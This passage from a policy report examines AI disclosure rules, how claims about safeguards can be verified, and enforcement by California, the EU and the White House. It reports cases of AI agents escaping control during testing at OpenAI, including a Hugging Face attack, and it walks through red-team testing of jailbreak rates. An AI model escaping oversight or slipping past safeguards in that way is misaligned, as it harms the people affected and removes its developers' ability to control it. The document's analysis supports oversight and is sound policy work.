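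Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August 2022 with open weights. The model was trained on a part of LAION-5B that included sexual images, and users could easily switch off its filter. Other programmers soon made tools that could learn a person's appearance from three to five photographs. Modified versions of Stable Diffusion became some of the main tools for making sexual images of people without their consent.

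#### Ten video models

The researchers then looked for a similar pattern in video. They chose ten families of open-weight models, each downloaded more than 10,000 times from Hugging Face in the month before 8 October 2025. They searched six Reddit forums, three of them devoted to sexual content, for the models' names. They also counted modified versions of the models on Civitai, a site where people share image and video models, and in an archive of that site.

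| Model family | Non-sexual results on Reddit | Sexual results on Reddit | Non-sexual versions on Civitai and archive | Sexual versions on Civitai and archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 16% | 40% | 41% | 62% |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 24% | 46% | 9% | 8% |
| HunyuanVideo | 9% | 6% | 24% | 16% |
| LTX-Video | 11% | Under 1% | 3% | 6% |
| The other six | 41% | 8% | 24% | 9% |

Wan, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Stable Video Diffusion accounted for about 86 percent of the sexual results on Reddit. On Civitai, Wan accounted for 94 percent of the sexual videos but also 91 percent of the non-sexual ones, so its high share there mostly reflects general popularity. The Reddit figures are better evidence that people favoured particular models for sexual content.

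The searches couldn't distinguish abuse from lawful sexual content. Kamachee and colleagues assumed that a model's popularity for sexual content in general indicates its use in non-consensual deepfakes. That assumption is plausible because both uses require similar abilities, but the percentages don't measure abuse.

#### What the developers reported

The developers disclosed very little about how they tried to prevent this misuse. Of the ten technical reports, only Wan's mentioned removing sexual material from the training data, in a single sentence. Only the report for Nvidia's Cosmos described tests for sexual content. None mentioned releasing the model in stages or using post-training methods to suppress its ability to generate sexual content, and none described testing whether further training could restore that ability. The licences for five models prohibited non-consensual sexual images,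 but a licence can't stop an anonymous user.

The researchers wrote to all ten developers and received one short reply. Without more information, they couldn't tell whether Alibaba had filtered carelessly or users had overcome a serious attempt to filter.

In this case, disclosing more about safeguards would probably help defenders more than attackers. A statement that a developer removed 95 percent of sexual images gives an abuser almost nothing to use, whereas releasing the weights gives an abuser the ability to make such images. The statement would also let other developers compare methods and let sites like Hugging Face decide which models need closer attention.

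#### What the comparison can show

DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion differed in their training data, filters and user communities, as well as in whether their weights were public, so comparing them can't show how much of the difference in misuse came from open weights.

Successive versions of Stable Diffusion make a better comparison because they came from the same company and all had open weights. Stability AI filtered sexual images more strictly for version 2, then apparently relaxed the filtering for its successor, SDXL. Civitai had 37,075 modified models tagged as sexual for version 1, 186 for version 2, and 19,015 for SDXL.

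The fall to 186 exaggerates the effect of filtering, because people made far fewer modified models of any kind from version 2. For every 100 non-sexual models, people made 49 sexual ones from version 1, 20 from version 2 and 69 from SDXL. The drop from version 1 to version 2 is still large, and the ratio rose again after the filtering apparently weakened. But the versions also differed in design, and some users may have disliked version 2 for other reasons. The evidence supports an association between filtering and less sexual use, but it doesn't establish the exact size of the effect.

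Keeping a model's weights private does not by itself prevent misuse. People used xAI's Grok to make sexualised images of women and children, as many as 7,751 in an hour. However, xAI could still change Grok for all its users, whereas Stability AI could not alter the copies of Stable Diffusion on people's computers.

Kamachee and colleagues argue that safeguards on new models can still help even though, as developers may object, abusers can use the old ones. They say many offenders are teenagers with little technical skill, so extra effort may put them off. They compare this with online piracy, where removing links to illegal copies from search results increased legal sales by 11 to 14 percent in one study. Piracy is a rather different activity, but the comparison shows that a barrier can work even when determined people get past it.

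### Giving different recipients different detail

Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that developers vary what they share, with whom and when, rather than publish everything or nothing. This is often called graded disclosure, and the redaction rules in California and the EU already allow some of it.

Take Anthropic's biological-weapons trial of Claude Opus 4, in which people with the model's help scored much higher than those with only the internet. A graded disclosure of that result might look like this:

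| Recipient | What it receives | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| The public | The purpose of the trial, the number of participants, both scores, whether the safeguards were on, and the decision about release | Compare models and question the decision |
| Vetted researchers | The types of task, the grading rules, the spread of scores, and supervised access to the model | Repeat the trial or find faults in its design |
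| Regulators | The exact tasks and answers, the stages at which the model helped most, and any known weaknesses in the filters | Check whether the safeguards cover the most dangerous stages, and demand changes if the law allows |

A would-be attacker could infer from the two scores that the model might be useful, but not how to use it. Publishing the exact tasks and best answers could be dangerous, because they might save an attacker months of work, while a vaccine or treatment could take far longer to develop. Regulators could read this material at the company's offices instead of keeping their own copy.

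Whether disclosure helps attackers also depends on its timing. Regulators need test results before a model is released, while they can still influence its safeguards. The public can have the scores on the day of release, but a description of a weakness in the filters can wait until the company has fixed it. If the weights are public, there may never be a safe time to publish a way around the safeguards, because people can keep using the old version indefinitely.

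Every additional recipient increases the chance of a leak. If each of five vetted researchers has an independent 1 percent chance of leaking the material, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5 percent. With 50 researchers, it is about 39 percent. This is a reason to give each group only what it needs, rather than send the full file to everyone who passes a background check.

Graded disclosure also lets a developer hide embarrassing results by calling them dangerous. An independent body could choose the vetted researchers, so a company can't exclude its critics. Bommasani and colleagues recommend legal protection for outside testers and whistleblowers. With this protection, a researcher could report that the public scores were misleading, or an employee could tell the regulator about a trial the company had left out.

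## Verification and enforcement of disclosures

Developers often hold most of the evidence about whether the safeguards they describe work. A bank or regulator that wants to rely on a developer's description needs a way to check it, and someone needs the power to act if it is false.

### Five ways to check a disclosure

| Method | Access it needs | What it can establish | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
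| Inspection by a regulator | Legal power to demand documents and test the model | Whether the public account matches the company's records | Officials may lack expertise or not know what to ask for |
| External audit | Records, staff and systems, usually with the company's consent | Whether the company followed its own procedures | The company may choose the auditor, pay the bill and limit the scope |
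| Testing by outsiders | The product, and permission to attack it | Whether a safeguard fails on particular requests | Testers can't see the training data, internal models or other users' conversations |
| Whistleblowers | A job inside the company | Facts that no outsider knew to ask about | Somebody must notice the problem and risk their career |
| Suits over false statements | Court orders for documents and testimony | Whether a particular statement was false or misleading | Cases are slow, and vague statements are hard to disprove |

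An investigation can uncover information that a company did not disclose publicly. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The two counts may use different definitions, and the incidents were malfunctions rather than misuse. But a company could under-report misuse in the same way, and readers of its threat reports would have no way to tell.

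Auditors can compare a company's records with its promises, for instance to check whether a test took place before a release. However, SB 53 lets each AI developer write its own safety framework, whereas accountants check a company's books against rules that apply to every company. An auditor could therefore correctly report that a developer had followed its framework even if the framework was weak.

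Outside testing works better for safeguards than for training data. Shen and colleagues point out that nobody can discover by questioning a model whether people consented to the use of their data, or how much the workers who labelled it earned. If a developer shares a sample of its data, a tester can examine whether the developer trained the model on it by seeing whether the model predicts that text unusually well. But a tester who doesn't know what to look for will find it very difficult to check whether the developer left anything out.

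SB 53's protection for safety staff also covers reports that a company has violated the Act, and large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. An engineer in another department may not qualify for this protection. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law, but it may not cover reports of decisions that are dangerous but legal.

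Competitors can sometimes sue over false statements too. In 2014 the US Supreme Court let the juice company POM Wonderful sue Coca-Cola over the label of a "pomegranate blueberry" drink that contained very little of either juice. A jury later found for Coca-Cola. A competitor knows the product and can pay for lawyers, but it sues to protect its own sales and may have similar practices to hide. The Federal Trade Commission was pursuing POM at the time over health claims POM had made.

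### Checking a claim of 99 percent

Suppose a developer's system card states that its safeguards block 99 percent of harmful requests. An outsider might check the claim as follows:

1. **Define it.** The tester asks which requests count as harmful, whether a partial answer counts as a block, and whether the figure applies to the chatbot, the version that other companies build on, or both.
2. **Write new requests.** The developer may have trained its safeguards on the published test sets.
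3. **Send the requests and count the failures.**
4. **Have two people read every apparent failure**, because a grader can mistake a harmless answer for a dangerous one.

If the claim is true and the tester sends 1,000 independent requests, about 10 should get through, with a standard deviation of

√(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 3.1

A tester who counts 25 failures has strong evidence against the claim, since if the claim were true, fewer than one in 10,000 tests would produce that many. Ten failures would fit the claim but wouldn't prove it. The 95 percent confidence interval for the failure rate would run from about 0.5 to 1.8 percent, so the safeguards could be letting through almost twice as many requests as the company says.

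Small grading errors matter when failures are rare. If safeguards fail in 10 of 1,000 tests and graders mistake one in every 100 proper refusals for a harmful answer, the graders will count about 20 failures. The measured failure rate will then be about 2 percent instead of 1 percent.

The mix of requests matters even more. Suppose 95 percent of the developer's test requests are blunt questions, of which the safeguards block 99.9 percent, and the other 5 percent are jailbreaks, of which they block 82 percent. The overall rate is

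0.95 × 0.999 + 0.05 × 0.82 ≈ 0.99

so the developer's figure is correct. But a tester who tries only jailbreaks will get through 18 percent of the time, and so will a criminal who knows how to write them. The developer should therefore publish separate rates for each kind of request.

The tester also needs the company's permission, because the company might otherwise notice hundreds of dangerous requests and close the account. That would suggest its monitoring works, but it would also end the test.

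Outsiders cannot learn from such a test how many harmful requests from real users get through. A regulator with access to the company's logs could look for these failures, but they would be hard to find. If one conversation in 1,000 includes a harmful request and the safeguards miss 1 percent of such requests, only one conversation in 100,000 contains a failure. Reviewers who read a million conversations could expect to find about 10. Software could narrow the search, but a filter that missed a request once may well miss it again.

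### What happened with nutrition labels

Supporters of AI transparency often compare it to nutrition labelling, which American regulators began to standardise in 1973. Shen and colleagues, drawing on research by the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling, find the comparison less encouraging than it sounds. In random samples taken in 1994, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that 48 percent of products had inaccurate labels for vitamins A and C. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture, which shares responsibility for food labels, later stopped random sampling. From 1998 to 2008, the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

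A food label is much easier to check than a claim about an AI safeguard. An inspector can buy the product in a shop and send it to a laboratory, whereas the result of testing a safeguard depends on how skillfully the tester questions the model. The food agencies also had many scientists on staff, but they still found it too expensive to check a significant share of products. Shen and colleagues note that government agencies have few experts on AI.

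The FDA faced hundreds of thousands of claims, but only about a dozen AI developers have published frontier safety frameworks. A regulator could examine every one of them each year, although each examination would take far more work than a vitamin test. Random sampling could still help with large collections of documents, such as training data summaries. If a regulator checked 300 documents at random and found errors in 48 percent, the margin of error would be only about 6 percentage points.

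### The restaurant grades reconsidered

Restaurant grades in Los Angeles County have long been a favourite example of disclosure that works. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie compared the county, which introduced the grades in 1998, with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999. They estimated that the grades reduced hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20 percent.

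Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader found in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019) that the 20 percent reduction disappeared when they expanded and corrected the hospital data and added records of illnesses that doctors must report by law.

The likely explanation is that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California before Los Angeles adopted the grades. For example, if an outbreak raised a county's yearly admissions from 1,000 to 1,250, they would fall by 20 percent when it ended and they returned to 1,000, even if no restaurant had become cleaner. Comparing the county with the rest of the state doesn't solve the problem if the outbreak was mostly in the south.

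Ho and colleagues tested this explanation by applying the original method to other Southern California counties, none of which had changed its grading. They found the same "effect" there, which should not have appeared if grades were responsible.

Their reanalysis is about illness, so diners and restaurants may still have responded to the grades. But the policy was meant to keep people healthy, and the best evidence that it did so no longer holds up. Similarly, if AI-assisted fraud fell after a disclosure law took effect, the cause might be that the police broke up a large gang that year.

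Ho had found other problems with restaurant grades in *Fudging the Nudge* (2012). Almost every restaurant in San Diego received an A, so the grade gave diners little information. In New York, grading shifted inspectors' time from serious hazards to disputes over grades. Shen and colleagues warn that enforcing AI disclosure rules could likewise divert staff from cases involving worse practices.

### When disclosure changes behaviour

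Fung, Graham and Weil argue that disclosure works when it becomes part of how people routinely make decisions. The information has to be valuable to the people who receive it, reach them when they are deciding, and be easy to understand. The organisation that discloses it must then notice how recipients respond and have a reason to improve.

Whether these conditions hold for AI misuse depends on the recipient:

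| Condition | A bank choosing a model | An AI company reading a competitor's threat report | A person a scammer contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The information is valuable | Yes, because weak safeguards could cost the bank money | Yes, if the same group might use its service | Yes, a warning could save their savings |
| It arrives in time | Usually, before the bank signs a contract | Only if the group hasn't changed its methods | Rarely, because the scammer decides what they see |
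| The recipient can understand it | Yes, with specialist staff | Yes, if the report gives technical details | Only if it is very simple |
| The discloser notices the response | Yes, it wins or loses a sale | Only if the competitor replies | Almost never |
| The discloser has a reason to improve | Yes, to win the contract | To some extent, to protect its reputation | Very little, unless a regulator or the press takes an interest |

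The bank meets the most conditions, but it cares mainly about misuse that could hurt it. It may insist on a model that resists hidden instructions in customers' emails, yet not care whether strangers can use the same model to make sexual deepfakes.

If every capable model has the same weakness, even well-informed customers can't put pressure on developers by switching. Shen and colleagues' argument about training data also applies in that case.

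Companies may also defeat the purpose of a disclosure rule by reporting too much. After American law began to require allergen labels for sesame, more products listed sesame as an ingredient. Shen and colleagues explain that a company is less likely to face a penalty for reporting too much than too little. An AI developer could likewise state that its data "may include" every category the law mentions.

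### Enforcement in California

In an early dispute over compliance with SB 53, a watchdog group called the Midas Project used published documents to allege in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity, and the group argued that the company had not applied the safeguards its framework required at that level. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI disputed the claim, saying the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods.

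The Midas Project could make its case without inside access, because it only had to compare OpenAI's framework with OpenAI's account of the model. But it couldn't sue OpenAI under SB 53, because only the Attorney General can enforce that law. The dispute also depended on the meaning of an ambiguous sentence that OpenAI had written.

The state's largest case so far concerns the attack on Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) says his department was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law. Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law,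 not SB 53.

Much of the complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public, assuring people that its experiments were under strict control and constant oversight while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), Bonta calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since the attack.

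The state wants court orders requiring OpenAI to change its practices, the return of profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. The maximum fine under SB 53 equals 400 of these penalties. However, California courts have sometimes counted each person who received a misleading statement as a separate violation, so the total could be much larger.

Other states have used general consumer protection laws. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, accusing them of concealing serious risks from ChatGPT's users. PPC Land (2026) reports that the claims include fraudulent misrepresentation and that the state wants up to $10,000 per violation. Boone counts at least eight states with lawsuits alleging, among other things, that ChatGPT has coached people to hurt themselves or others. States without an AI transparency law can therefore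 still sue companies over misleading safety claims.

AB 2013 is harder to enforce, because the Attorney General would probably have to rely on the Unfair Competition Law here too. A private person could sue under the same law, but would have to show a financial loss caused by the missing disclosure. An author whose book is in the training data might have lost money because of the copying rather than because the developer failed to disclose it. A successful plaintiff could win only restitution or a court order.

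Developers also have a reason to omit information from their AB 2013 statements. Honestly disclosing their data sources could help a copyright owner bring a much more expensive lawsuit. Shen and colleagues argue that a developer might rationally prefer the smaller risk of violating the disclosure law.

### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission can go further than California in checking a disclosure. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, test the model or appoint independent experts to test it, and request access to the source code if necessary. It can also fine a company for answering with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

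The Commission has begun with information requests. In October, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins they had disclosed in July. It had found the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. The requests also covered external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models, which is also relevant to misuse.

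On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission would confirm only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the replies.

The companies may have a good legal defence, because the Act exempts research and both sets of break-ins happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as failures to assess risk during internal research, but legal experts have questioned whether the law covers such failures. Misuse of a released product would be a simpler case, because companies would find it much harder to invoke the research exemption.

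### The White House accord

The US federal government has relied on voluntary promises. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that President Trump and six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight on 29 September 2026. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Basu (2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

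The accord originally had no deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House published several, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists. By 31 December, each company has agreed to:

- form an internal team to monitor model safety;
- hire an external auditor;
- announce a timetable for technical safety controls.

The companies have promised to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have an independent committee of each board meet to review compliance.

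Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the published deadlines don't include one for releasing their findings. A company could meet the deadline by hiring an auditor on 31 December, then keep the report private. The pledges are voluntary, so the accord gives no official the power to fine a company that misses the deadline.

The promised controls also deal mainly with malfunction. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story carried by the Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying they should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That describes the break-ins of July 2026 better than a fraudster using a chatbot as designed. An auditor hired to monitor "model safety" could also examine protections against misuse, but only if the contract allows it.

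### Whether SB 53 has a check of its own

ARI, an American advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* that SB 53 requires companies to keep their promises without giving anyone a regular way to find out whether they do. It expects enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions, which would probably expose only fairly egregious violations. ARI wants a federal law to require third-party checks.

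Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* also criticises the lack of mandatory audits and a dedicated regulator. It scores SB 53 no higher than "partial" on any of ten principles, but the scores partly reflect the choice of principles. For example, SB 53 gets zero for data stewardship, although California deals with training data in a separate law.

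SB 53's defenders can answer that the law gives companies reasons to tell the truth. It bans false statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they are following their frameworks. A company that lies can be fined, and it cannot legally fire a safety employee for reporting the lie to the Attorney General. Even ARI accepts that SB 53 makes companies' commitments legally binding.

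Whistleblowing works best against deliberate lies. If a company claims that it tested whether a model could help with biological weapons but never ran the test, several employees will probably know. Any of them could provide evidence, and the company can't be sure that all of them will stay silent.

It is much weaker for honest mistakes. Suppose a developer believes its filters block 99 percent of requests for help with such weapons, but its test questions were too easy. Nobody inside the company knows the figure is misleading, so a whistleblower has nothing to report. The company could also rely on the Act's good-faith exception. An outsider with harder questions could find the problem, but the law doesn't require the company to allow outside testing.

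The false-statement rule also does not cover statements about most everyday misuse. For example, a false claim about a filter for romance scams would not normally concern catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it, though the state could still sue under the Unfair Competition Law.

Ziosi and colleagues, who defend SB 53's approach, also say that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI models. The framework for independent assessors and the register of auditors that the state approved in September could help, although neither requires a developer to hire an auditor.
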